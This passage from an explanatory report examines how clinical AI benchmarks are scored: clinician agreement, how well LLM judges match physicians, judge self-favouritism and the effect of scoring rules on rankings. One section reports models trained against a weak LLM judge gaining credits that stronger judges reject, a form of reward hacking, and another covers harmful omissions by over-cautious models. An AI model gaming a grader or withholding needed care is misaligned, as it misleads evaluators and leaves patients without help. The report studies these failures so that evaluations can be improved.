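The choice of statistic does not explain the gap between the psychiatrists and the VERA-MH clinicians. Jafari and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.15 across all eight qualities, compared with 0.77 for VERA-MH.

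The number of levels probably doesn't explain the differences in agreement either. The psychiatrists had five grades and the VERA-MH clinicians had four options. The early version of VERA-MH had five options, but Belli and colleagues merged two of them before counting matches. Agreement between pairs of clinicians rose from 43% in the early version to 83% in the later one, with matches counted on four levels in both.

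The cases explain part of the difference. The VERA-MH clinicians used "Best Practice" for 31% of ratings, "Suboptimal" for 34% and "High Potential for Harm" for 24%, so the conversations varied in quality. The psychiatrists mostly saw replies they considered good. The mix of ratings matters even more in a comparison with HealthBench. Pairs of HealthBench physicians agreed 78% of the time, close to the 83% for VERA-MH, but HealthBench's kappa is only about half of VERA-MH's alpha because most HealthBench labels were "met".

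Training probably also helped. The VERA-MH clinicians practised beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The feedback did not visibly improve agreement, since alpha was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations and 0.77 for all 90, but it may have prevented a larger decline. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health, which developed the benchmark, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared workplace culture may have raised their agreement.

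The wording of the rubric may affect agreement most. The two psychiatrists who disagreed over disclaimers would have had less to disagree about under VERA-MH, because its rubric already classes a failure to disclose AI status as "Suboptimal". High agreement on such a rule shows that clinicians can apply it, but not that they think it is right. Psychiatrist C, for example, might follow the rule and still consider it too lenient.

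*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) credits a later format with improving agreement, both among clinicians and between clinicians and the judge. In this format, the rater answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious failings and moving on to the next aspect after finding a failing. The explanation is plausible, but the training, the conversations and the option definitions also changed between versions. To isolate the effect of the format, the same clinicians would have to rate the same conversations with both formats.

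Yes-or-no questions can also leave the standard unclear. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians judged replies to people in suicidal or self-harm crises, using yes-or-no criteria written for each conversation. Their average kappa was 0.64. They agreed least, 75.1% of the time, on whether the reply had recognised the crisis. The criteria did not specify whether the reply had to name the user's distress or could show understanding in another way. Zheng and colleagues describe similar borderline cases in ClinConsensus, where a plausible answer only implies the follow-up plan or the threshold for an emergency.

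Raters who share a rubric also avoid disagreeing about what belongs in it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared how different clinicians' own rubrics ranked the same outputs from a clinical AI system. The median rank correlation between two clinicians' rubrics was 0.38 to 0.57, depending on the experiment. Without ties, two rubrics with correlations in that range would put about 69 to 79% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

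### OpenAI's clinician review

Developers already rely on judgements like these to decide whether a new model is safer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review in which psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether each of more than 1,800 responses to difficult mental-health conversations was desirable or undesirable. The updated GPT-5 gave fewer undesirable responses than the older GPT-4o in all three areas.

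| Area | Responses reviewed | Fall in undesirable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

Clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. The strength of this agreement depends on how often they chose "undesirable", which OpenAI did not publish. If they chose it half the time, kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54, but if they chose it 20% of the time, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. The accompanying *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) contains only scores from automated graders.

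The improvement can be real even if clinicians disagree this often. Random errors would make it look smaller than it was. Suppose the true rate of undesirable responses fell from 40% to 20%, and each clinician mislabelled 14% of responses at random. Two clinicians would then disagree 24% of the time, and the measured rate would fall from 43% to 28%, a drop of about a third instead of half.

If clinicians instead disagreed because they had different standards, the size of the improvement would depend on whose standard OpenAI used. For example, if the update mainly added reminders that the user is talking to an AI, psychiatrist C would see a large improvement and psychiatrist A hardly any. OpenAI could check this by publishing the change separately for each clinician.

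### Error to average away or information to keep

Averaging clinicians' ratings works if their errors are random, but it can require a large panel. Raising the ICC for active listening to 0.80 would take ten psychiatrists like those in Jafari and colleagues' study, according to the formula for averaged ratings. Reaching the same ICC for boundaries would take 42, many more than an ordinary study recruits.

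If raters disagree because they apply different standards, a larger panel makes the average more stable but not more meaningful. When psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. In the rubric, a 3 means that the reply has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

Clinician C gave almost every reply a 2 for boundaries, which lowers all the averages by a similar amount and barely changes their order, so developers can still use the average to compare models. But if a reply has to reach a fixed grade to pass, adding C to the panel could fail replies that A and B would both have accepted.

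A third opinion can settle a disagreement without showing which side was right. Philipp and colleagues obtained an extra physician's rating for 2,770 answers whose correctness was still unresolved, which settled 92% of them. The majority view is a reasonable guide on a factual question, such as whether a dose is correct, but it may reflect only who happened to be on the panel when the question is whether a chatbot must remind a suicidal user that it is an AI.

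Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement is random by showing clinicians the same response twice, weeks apart. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If clinicians are that inconsistent when they rate chatbot responses, much of their disagreement with each other is noise, and averaging their ratings is the right response. If their ratings are stable, they disagree because they apply different standards, and someone has to choose between those standards.

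Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping all the ratings instead of reducing them to one number. This is most valuable when only one clinician sees a danger. If two VERA-MH clinicians choose "Best Practice" and one chooses "High Potential for Harm", the majority rating of "Best Practice" omits the warning. The third clinician may have been the only one to notice that the chatbot never gave a crisis line.

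Failing every response that any one clinician considers dangerous would reject too many safe ones. If each clinician independently flagged 5% of safe responses by mistake, a panel of ten would reject about 40% of them. A lone warning is better treated as a reason to review the response again, with the dissenting clinician explaining what they saw.

Keeping both sets of labels also shows how much a result depends on one person's standard. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters classified 94 messages from users of mental-health chatbots. Where the raters differed, the researchers used the more experienced rater's label. Recalculating the results with the other rater's labels raised the number of crisis messages from 18 to 26. A safety filter that caught only the original 18 would detect 100% of crisis messages by the more experienced rater's standard and at most 69%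 by the other's.

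## How well language-model judges match experts

A panel of clinicians can rate a few hundred responses, but a large benchmark needs tens of thousands of judgements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results against 41,180 HealthBench criteria, because their coders had no clinical training and could not have graded so many by hand. They report that the summaries earned 38.2% of the available points, a figure that depends on how well GPT-4.1 judges.

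### One judging call

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, published the full instructions for their judges. Each call contains a user's question, a model's answer and a numbered list of all the criteria for that question. There is no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on its own medical knowledge. For each criterion, the judge returns a short explanation and then "true" or "false", in a machine-readable format.

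Under its instructions, the judge must require every part of a criterion but treat items that follow "such as", "for example" or "including" as optional examples. This works for the household energy tips in the instructions but is riskier in medicine, where an answer could meet the criterion "lists warning signs, including chest pain and fainting" without mentioning fainting.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried sending the judges one criterion at a time, as ClinConsensus does. On medical answers that experts had labelled, this changed the judges' agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. Sending criteria separately therefore multiplies the number of requests, with little apparent gain in accuracy.

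A scoring program also needs a rule for judge output that it cannot read. ClinConsensus counts the criterion as "not met", which can only lower the score because all its criteria describe something desirable. In a rubric with penalties, the same rule would sometimes raise the score, because "not met" would mean that the response avoided a fault. Philipp and colleagues prevented invalid verdicts by restricting their judges' output to a fixed set of labels.

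In *MeditronFO*, a project to train fully open medical models, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers by reading the probability that a language-model judge assigned to each of three fixed outputs: the first answer wins, the second wins, or they are equal. They did this instead of having the judge write a verdict, and the results agreed with clinicians about as well as written verdicts did.

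### Agreement with HealthBench's physicians

HealthBench's physician labels make it possible to compare judges with physicians on the same yes-or-no criteria. On a random sample of 3,000 labelled examples, Agnoli and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians, and 0.681 between physicians. This replicated a finding by HealthBench's developers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B, a model that anyone can download, on all 29,511 cases. Its macro-F1 with the physicians was 0.698, compared with 0.672 between physicians.

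These figures are low for both judges and physicians. The F1 score between two physicians is about 0.85 for "met" but only about 0.51 for "not met", given how often they chose "met" and how often they disagreed. When one physician decides that a response fails a criterion, a second agrees about half the time. A judge with a macro-F1 of 0.70 is unlikely to do much better.

The labels also cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, so the macro-F1 figures do not measure how well a judge handles the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation. Those criteria make up much of the score.

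### What "as good as a physician" means

A judge can agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other, because physicians' errors lower both rates. Suppose every criterion has a right answer and each physician finds it 86% of the time, with independent errors. Two physicians will then agree 76% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time will agree with a physician 79% of the time, and even a perfect judge will agree only 86% of the time.

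This reasoning fails if physicians disagree because they have different standards. A judge then gets the highest agreement by following the most common standard, whether or not it is the safest. In the study of three psychiatrists, a judge that never required the chatbot to remind users that it is an AI would have agreed with psychiatrist A more often than with psychiatrist C, without being more accurate than either.

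Measured agreement also depends on what the judges are compared with. In Philipp and colleagues' German study, ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked answers to 200 medical questions as correct or incorrect. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One physician with another | 0.612 |
| One physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.709 |
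| Gemini 3 Flash with the majority of all ten | 0.694 |
| The other eight judges with the majority of all ten | 0.327 to 0.616 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks better than a physician in the first row and slightly worse in the second. The second row is the fairer comparison because agreement with a majority verdict tends to be higher than agreement with an individual, as with VERA-MH's judge.

Combining judges hardly helped. Philipp and colleagues searched for the best group of judges and found that a majority vote of five had a kappa of 0.695, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that small gain is probably overstated, because they chose and tested the group on the same questions.

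Agreement figures also don't measure how serious a judge's errors are. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used two LLM judges to check the medical questions and answers in their training data. The judges found only three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims. Ten errors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but a judge that misses errors like these could still have high agreement with experts if most items are correct.

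### How a different judge changes the score

Two judges can have similar macro-F1 scores and still score the same model very differently. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared their own HealthBench results for the open model gpt-oss-120b with the scores OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The "Hard" column covers 1,000 difficult conversations, and the "Consensus" column only the 34 shared criteria.

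| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

The Gemma and Qwen judges scored identical answers, so the 9-point gap between them on the full benchmark comes entirely from the judge. OpenAI's scores come from separate answers that the model wrote at the same low reasoning effort. However, Gemma's 59.9% is higher than even the 57.6% OpenAI reported at high effort, so Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge.

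With GPT-4.1 as the judge, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high added 4.6 points to its score, while replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma as the judge added 6.9. A developer who compared a new model's score with a published score from a different judge could therefore mistake the effect of the judge for an improvement in the model.

Gemma's scores were 11.6 points higher than GPT-4.1's on Hard and 6.4 points lower on Consensus, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the difference. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues conclude that Gemma is more lenient on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on criteria shared across conversations.

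But a judge could produce much of this pattern while treating both kinds of criteria alike. Suppose it credits 15% of the criteria GPT-4.1 rejects and rejects 8% of those GPT-4.1 credits. If GPT-4.1 credits 23% of the criteria in a difficult set, this judge will credit 33%, because there are many rejected criteria to credit by mistake. If GPT-4.1 credits 91% in an easy set, the judge will credit only 85%. HealthBench's points and penalties make the real calculation more complex, but the example shows that a judge's leniency can depend on how good the answers are.

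Such a judge also understates the gap between a weak model and a strong one. In this example, a true difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7.

Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors if experts label a sample of the same kind of criteria. Agnoli and colleagues did this for another classifier, which checked whether web pages supported the statements in Google's summaries. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that the coders considered supported. The researchers used these error rates to adjust their estimate. The same correction would not be possible for most of HealthBench's criteria, because physicians labelled only the shared ones.

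### Binary items, grades and overall verdicts

The highest agreement comes from a benchmark with yes-or-no items. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PhysAssistBench, which tests whether a model can look up and interpret hospital records at a physician's request. The benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the model's answer, the relevant facts from the patient's record and the rubric items. It gave the same verdict as human annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 items.

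Du and colleagues report raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. The answers in this test earned about 70% of the available marks. If the judge and the annotators each chose "met" about that often, kappa would be about 0.89, so chance would explain little of the agreement.

However, the annotators were researchers trained in language processing and clinical AI, not clinicians. Many items test whether the answer reports a fact correctly, and the judge is given the correct value. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5. The result is good evidence that a judge can check an answer against a record, but weaker evidence that it can decide whether advice is safe.

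*MIRA* (2026) uses a graded scale to score answers to low-risk health questions in English and Chinese. Xu, Yang and colleagues worded each question in several ways to test whether people who use simpler language get less information. The judge, again GPT-5.4-mini, grades answers from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using a checklist of what a complete answer to each question should contain. Xu and colleagues compared its grades with human grades for 230 answers.

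| Judgement | Identical verdicts | Agreement statistic |
|---|---|---|
| PhysAssistBench items, yes or no | 95% | kappa of about 0.89 (estimated) |
| MIRA, completeness, 1 to 5 | 83% | weighted kappa of 0.82 |
| MIRA, information lost through simplification, 1 to 5 | 82% | weighted kappa of 0.79 |
| MIRA, practical next steps, 1 to 5 | 73% | weighted kappa of 0.77 |

Nearly all the differences on MIRA were of one grade, and quadratic weights give those substantial credit. A one-grade difference can still matter because, on the scale for lost information, a 2 means the user can still make a basic judgement, while a 3 means vague language has replaced something the user needs. The models' average grades ranged from 2.2 to 2.9, so many of the one-grade differences were probably between a 2 and a 3.

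The judge and the annotators also agreed perfectly on two other scales, for evasive answers and excessive disclaimers. But almost every answer got a 1 on both, so the result doesn't show that the judge would recognise an evasive answer.

PhysAssistBench and MIRA differ in their questions, reference material and annotators, so the table can't show that judges are more reliable with two levels than with five. Both give the judge detailed reference material for each question, which may explain much of the high agreement.

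Yan and colleagues made a more direct comparison for LiveMedBench. GPT-4.1 judged answers to 50 cases against 292 yes-or-no criteria, and in a second method an LLM judge rated each answer as a whole. The yes-or-no scores correlated at 0.54 with physicians' scores, and the overall ratings at 0.26. Yan and colleagues say that the overall judge was too generous, partly because it favoured long answers, and that it gave credit to answers with dangerous errors.

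The comparison favours checklists but is not conclusive. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.31 to 0.71 for the checklist and −0.02 to 0.50 for the overall rating. The physicians also judged the answers against the same criteria, which would bring their scores closer to the checklist scores than to an overall rating. On individual criteria, the judge's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.76, well below the 0.89 between the two physicians. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* found that different clinicians' rubrics can rank the same answers differently, so even a judge that matched these two physicians perfectly might not satisfy others.

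Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested a third format, in which the judge chooses the better of two answers. They used 576 pairs on which all the clinicians had chosen the same winner or called a tie. Gemma-4-31B agreed with the clinicians at a kappa of 0.58, or 0.72 when ties were excluded. Agreement would probably be lower on a set that included pairs that divided the clinicians.

The judge and the clinicians agreed least on which answer was safer, with a kappa of 0.31, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the other qualities, such as clinical soundness and clarity. The clinicians had the same kappa with each other on safety, so matching their choice is weak evidence that the judge picked the safer answer.

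The order of the answers mattered too. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, and Gemma's verdict changed in at least 49 of the 576 pairs, which they counted as ties. A judge that scores one answer at a time avoids this problem.

General ability did not guarantee agreement with the clinicians either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them on 65.5% of the pairs, while the freely downloadable Gemma-4-31B agreed on 76.6%. Developers need to test even the strongest models on the task they will judge.

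### Own answers and doubtful cases

A judge may favour its own developer's models. Philipp and colleagues tested this on 3,800 German questions, each with answers from five models. For each answer, they compared the verdict of the model that wrote it with the average verdict of judges from other model families.

Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct less often than they did, by 4 points. Judges also favoured answers from a related model in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points.

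Favouritism may not explain all of these gaps. The calculation does not subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that scores every model too high will also appear to favour itself. A better test would compare a judge's gap on its own answers with its gap on other models' answers. MIRA's much smaller check found no sign that GPT-5.4-mini favoured GPT-5.4, but it included only 27 answers from GPT-5.4.

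The German study also let raters abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. Physicians abstained more often as questions became harder. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest.

Seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.5% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. The two weakest judges abstained most often, in 4% and 6% of cases, but their abstentions did not rise steadily with difficulty. A high abstention rate therefore did not show that a judge could identify cases beyond its competence.

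A judge that can answer only "met" or "not met" cannot abstain, so a guess looks the same as a well-founded verdict. Adding a "can't tell" option would not be enough for judges that almost never use it. An evaluator could instead send a case to a clinician when several different judges disagree, but this would miss errors they all make.

### Judges in training

All these tests use answers that were not optimized to score well with the judge. In training, a model generates many answers and learns to produce more of those the judge scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

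Mahmoud and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge supplied the reward for two training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on medical questions and one on science questions. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers as a check but did not influence the training.

The two training judges look similar on ordinary answers. Measured against medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.802, about the same as the panel members. A developer might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini despite the four-point difference, because GPT-OSS-120B costs much more to run.

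To see what happened in training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested each model on 300 new questions after every 25 training steps. They looked at criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

wrong-credit rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members rejected / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
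| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15 to 21% | stayed at 19 to 28% |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the three panel members unanimously rejected nearly two-thirds of the apparent new gains. The judge's score kept rising even though the panel's had levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and the share of gains rejected unanimously again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

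The rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes, because genuine improvements become rarer as training goes on and a constant number of mistakes would then make up a growing share of the new credits. But HealthBench, which was not used in training, provides separate evidence of harm. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best HealthBench score, 29.3%, at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to it.

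The panel may also be wrong. Its unanimous verdicts had a macro-F1 of 0.805 against medical experts, in a test that used other models' answers and different rubrics. Requiring all three members to reject a credit makes the measure cautious, because it leaves out any mistake that at least one member shares with the training judge. The measure could still count some valid credits as wrong if all three are too strict.

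Running three expensive judges throughout training may be impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score. A developer could stop training there, whereas one relying on GPT-4o-mini's own scores would have continued almost to the end.

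### Three ways to credit a criterion wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their training runs and used language models to sort them by type of mistake. The table gives an invented example of each type for the chest-pain criterion "Tells the user in the first two sentences to call emergency services now."

| Mistake | Share | A reply that the judge might wrongly credit |
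|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Tells the user to call emergency services, but only in the last sentence |
| Assumes something the reply does not state | 34.6% | Opens with "This could be a heart attack" but never says to call anyone |
| Matches the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Opens by explaining how ambulance crews treat chest pain |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same for both judges. The proportions also changed little during training and between medicine and science. A stronger judge therefore makes fewer mistakes overall but doesn't eliminate any one kind.

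Yes-or-no criteria limit only the judge's answer, so they do not prevent these mistakes. The judge still has to interpret the criterion and the reply, and it must give borderline cases either full credit or none. In a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, it accepted one element when the criterion required two, although its instructions were to require every part.

A rubric writer can split a compound criterion into separate ones that are easier to check. For the chest-pain reply, the separate criteria might be that it tells the user to call emergency services, that it says to do so now, and that this advice comes in the first two sentences. But under a weighted sum, a reply that leaves the call until the last sentence would then earn some of the points, which the original criterion was meant to prevent. A conjunctive rule would prevent this by awarding points only if all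 three criteria are met, with a program rather than the judge enforcing that condition.

Splitting a criterion into shorter ones does not help when the judge credits a reply with content it doesn't contain or accepts a sentence that only shares the criterion's topic, because the judge can make either mistake on even a very short criterion. A developer could also require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and a program could then confirm that the quotation is one of the first two sentences of the reply. The judge could still quote a real sentence about ambulance crews as if it were an instruction for the man to call an ambulance, so a clinician would need to check a sample of the quotations.

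## When the scoring rule changes which model ranks first

Scores can be several points too high or too low and still rank models in the right order. If a developer just wants to choose between two models, the scoring rule matters only if it changes the choice.

### Two models and ten criteria

In this invented example, a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, one of them critical. Model A always meets the critical criterion and seven others. Model B always meets nine of the ten, but it misses the critical one in 20% of its answers.

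| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | 90% |
| Critical criterion worth 3 times each other one | 83% | 88% |
| Critical criterion worth 6 times each other one | 87% | 87% |
| Critical criterion worth 10 times each other one | 89% | 85% |
| Veto on the critical criterion | 80% | 72% |
| Credit only for meeting all ten | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the critical criterion is worth w points and each other criterion is worth 1 point. Model A always earns w + 7. Model B earns w + 8 on 80% of its answers and 9 on the rest, for an average of 0.8w + 8.2. Model A therefore leads when w is greater than 6, and Model B leads when w is less than 6.

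The conjunctive rule in the last row gives both models zero, even though B fails the most important criterion for one user in five and A never fails it.

The rarer the critical failure, the more weight it needs. If B misses the critical criterion in a share q of its answers, A leads only when

w > 1 + 1/q

| How often B misses the critical criterion | Weight at which A draws level | B's score with a veto (A scores 80%) |
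|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 72% |
| 10% | 11 | 81% |
| 5% | 21 | 86% |
| 2% | 51 | 88% |

Even a veto puts B first once its failure rate drops below about 11%, because B loses only the 90% it would otherwise have scored on each vetoed answer. HealthBench's range of points has a similar limit. Suppose the critical criterion earns 10 points, missing it triggers a 10-point penalty, and each other criterion is worth 1 point. Model A then leads only if B's failure rate is above about 5%. At a failure rate of 2%, B would still have the higher average under either rule, so a developer who would not accept a model that misses 2% of emergencies has to check that rate separately.

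### Splitting bundled criteria

Dixit and Hosseini restructured criteria in HealthBench Professional and measured the effect on the model ranking. Many of the original criteria combine several requirements under "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini made each requirement a separate criterion and divided the original points equally among them. The same judge then regraded the same responses, so any change came from the rubric's structure.

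The effect depends on the kind of bundle. For example, an 8-point bundle with four parts becomes four criteria worth 2 points each.

| Bundle | What the response does | Points before splitting | Points after splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least one of", earns points | Meets one part | 8 | 2 |
| "All of", earns points | Meets three parts | 0 | 6 |
| "At least one of", penalty | Makes one of the four errors | −8 | −2 |
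| "All of", penalty | Makes three of the four errors | 0 | −6 |

Splitting an "at least one of" bundle lowers the score because meeting one part no longer earns full credit, while splitting an "all of" bundle raises it because meeting some parts now earns partial credit. Both effects reverse for penalties, which subtract points.

In conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, splitting the bundle lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the model and the judge. In conversations with an "all of" bundle, it raised the score by 18.9 points. If the judge had only become stricter or more lenient, scores would have moved in the same direction for both kinds of bundle.

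The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller, because many conversations contain no bundle. Dixit and Hosseini had two judges, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, grade six models on 512 conversations. Splitting every bundle lowered scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under the Qwen judge and by 0.6 to 2.2 points under the GLM judge. The models' ranking did not change under either judge.

On MentalHealthBench, splitting mostly raised scores, by up to 1.8 points. Penalties make up 53% of that benchmark's "at least one of" bundles, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. The four models tested on MentalHealthBench also kept their order.

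The order held because splitting affected all the models' scores about equally. Two models change places only if the change in rule moves their scores by amounts that differ by more than the gap between them. Under the Qwen judge, the largest and smallest falls in score on HealthBench Professional differed by only 1.2 points. But two pairs of neighbouring models were within a point of each other, so the order might have changed with other models. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model and used the 313 conversations that all seven had answered, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under the GLM judge.

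Replacing the judge changed the ranking more than splitting the bundles did. The Qwen judge put GLM-5.2 third with 47.5% and Qwen3.8 27B fourth with 45.6%. The GLM judge reversed their order, with 48.2% for Qwen3.8 27B and 47.6% for GLM-5.2. Each judge scored the other developer's model higher. Zheng and colleagues also found that some models changed places on ClinConsensus when a stricter judge applied the same criteria.

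A change in score doesn't show that the original rule was wrong. A physician may have written "at least one of" because one part is enough. For example, a reply that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance doesn't also need to tell him to ask a neighbour for a lift. Dixit and Hosseini leave it to clinicians to decide which version better reflects the quality of a response.

Other benchmarks have had similarly stable rankings. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, gives its criteria weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10. The researchers tried several other scales, including a steeper one of 1, 9, 25 and 100, and tripled the weight of each category in turn. No model moved more than one place in the ranking.

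A rule that rarely applies may also leave the ranking unchanged. The scorer in *MedEvoEval* (2026), a benchmark of simulated doctors, first checks the diagnosis and then lowers the grade if the treatment plan is seriously wrong. The second step changed whether an answer counted as strictly correct in only 5% of cases, and four models ranked in the same order without it.

### A high score with a high harm rate

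In most of these tests, the researchers changed the weights or structure of a compensatory score. Ranking models by how often the same responses fail a safety criterion changes the order more. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models on 47 questions about women's health, with three answers per question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each answer on 23 criteria. The harm rate is the share of answers that failed the criterion for unsafe advice, the criterion for unsafe omissions, or both.

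| Model | Mean score (place) | Answers scoring at least 80% (place) | Harm rate (place, lowest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% (1) | 35.5% (1) | 12.8% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.1% (2) | 22.7% (3) | 27.0% (2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.8% (3) | 21.3% (4) | 47.5% (joint 9) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 64.7% (4) | 25.5% (2) | 32.6% (4) |
| Mistral Large | 60.2% (8) | 11.3% (7) | 30.5% (3) |

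Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on all three measures, so a developer who could use any model would make the same choice under each scoring rule. The rule would matter to a developer who had to choose between GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large, because GPT-5.4 scores almost seven points higher on average but its answers fail a safety criterion about 50% more often.

This can happen because of how the rubric is weighted. It gives 6 points for avoiding unsafe advice and takes away 5 for giving it. Raw scores range from −58 to +92, so the 11-point difference is worth only about 7 percentage points. A response that failed this criterion and met all the others would score 93%, and one that failed both safety criteria would score 87%. Both would count as "Correct", because the cutoff is 80%, although Maurya and colleagues say that penalties of this kind prevent a dangerous response from scoring well. In practice,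 a dangerous answer usually fails other criteria too, such as the one for the main clinical conclusion.

The judge was one of the models under test, and it ranked itself second, behind a model from the same developer. A second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the two judges agreed on only 52% of the labels for individual answers (correct, partly correct or incorrect). The first judge was also told to fail each criterion unless the answer clearly met it, so the harm rates may be too high for every model.

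### Commission and omission in IatroBench

WHBench's harm rate combines unsafe advice with unsafe omissions, while Gringras's IatroBench scores them separately. IatroBench's 60 scenarios mostly involve a conflict between a model's caution and what the patient needs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the scores in this table using a structured evaluation written by a physician, checking each response against six to eight critical actions before grading the harm.

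| Model | Mean commission harm (0 to 3) | Mean omission harm (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest commission harm but the second-highest omission harm. In a weighted sum of the two scores, it would rank above Opus only if a point of commission harm counted about five times as much as a point of omission harm.

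However, this reversal depends on how the evaluation treats blank responses. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 18 of its 125 scored responses, and each blank counted as the worst possible omission, a 4. Without the blanks, its omission harm falls to 0.64, lower than Opus's. Removing them would also raise its commission harm slightly, to about 0.11, if each blank had been scored as having no commission harm. GPT-5.2 would still be ahead on both measures, so it would lead whatever their weights.

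Whether the blanks should count depends on their cause. In the main run, 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 blank responses had used the whole output limit of 2,048 tokens. Gringras did not record why the responses stopped, so the cause could have been the limit or a content filter. A blank reply is useless to someone in an emergency, so a score of 4 is reasonable if users would also receive blanks. If the test's limit produced them, the score is little evidence of how the product performs. Gringras's preregistered analysis plan excluded blank responses.

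Opus also graded its own responses, and no other judge has repeated the structured evaluation. Gringras no longer has the individual commission scores for 245 of the 785 responses, so other researchers can't recalculate that column in full.

The comparison between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large is stronger evidence that a single measure can mislead. Their commission harm scores are nearly identical, at 0.60 and 0.61, so a benchmark that measured only harmful statements would rate them about equally. But 98% of Llama's responses had an omission score of 2 or more, compared with 17% of Mistral's. Neither model scored the responses in the structured evaluation, and the gap is far too large for a few unusual responses to explain.

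### How one question hid most of the omissions

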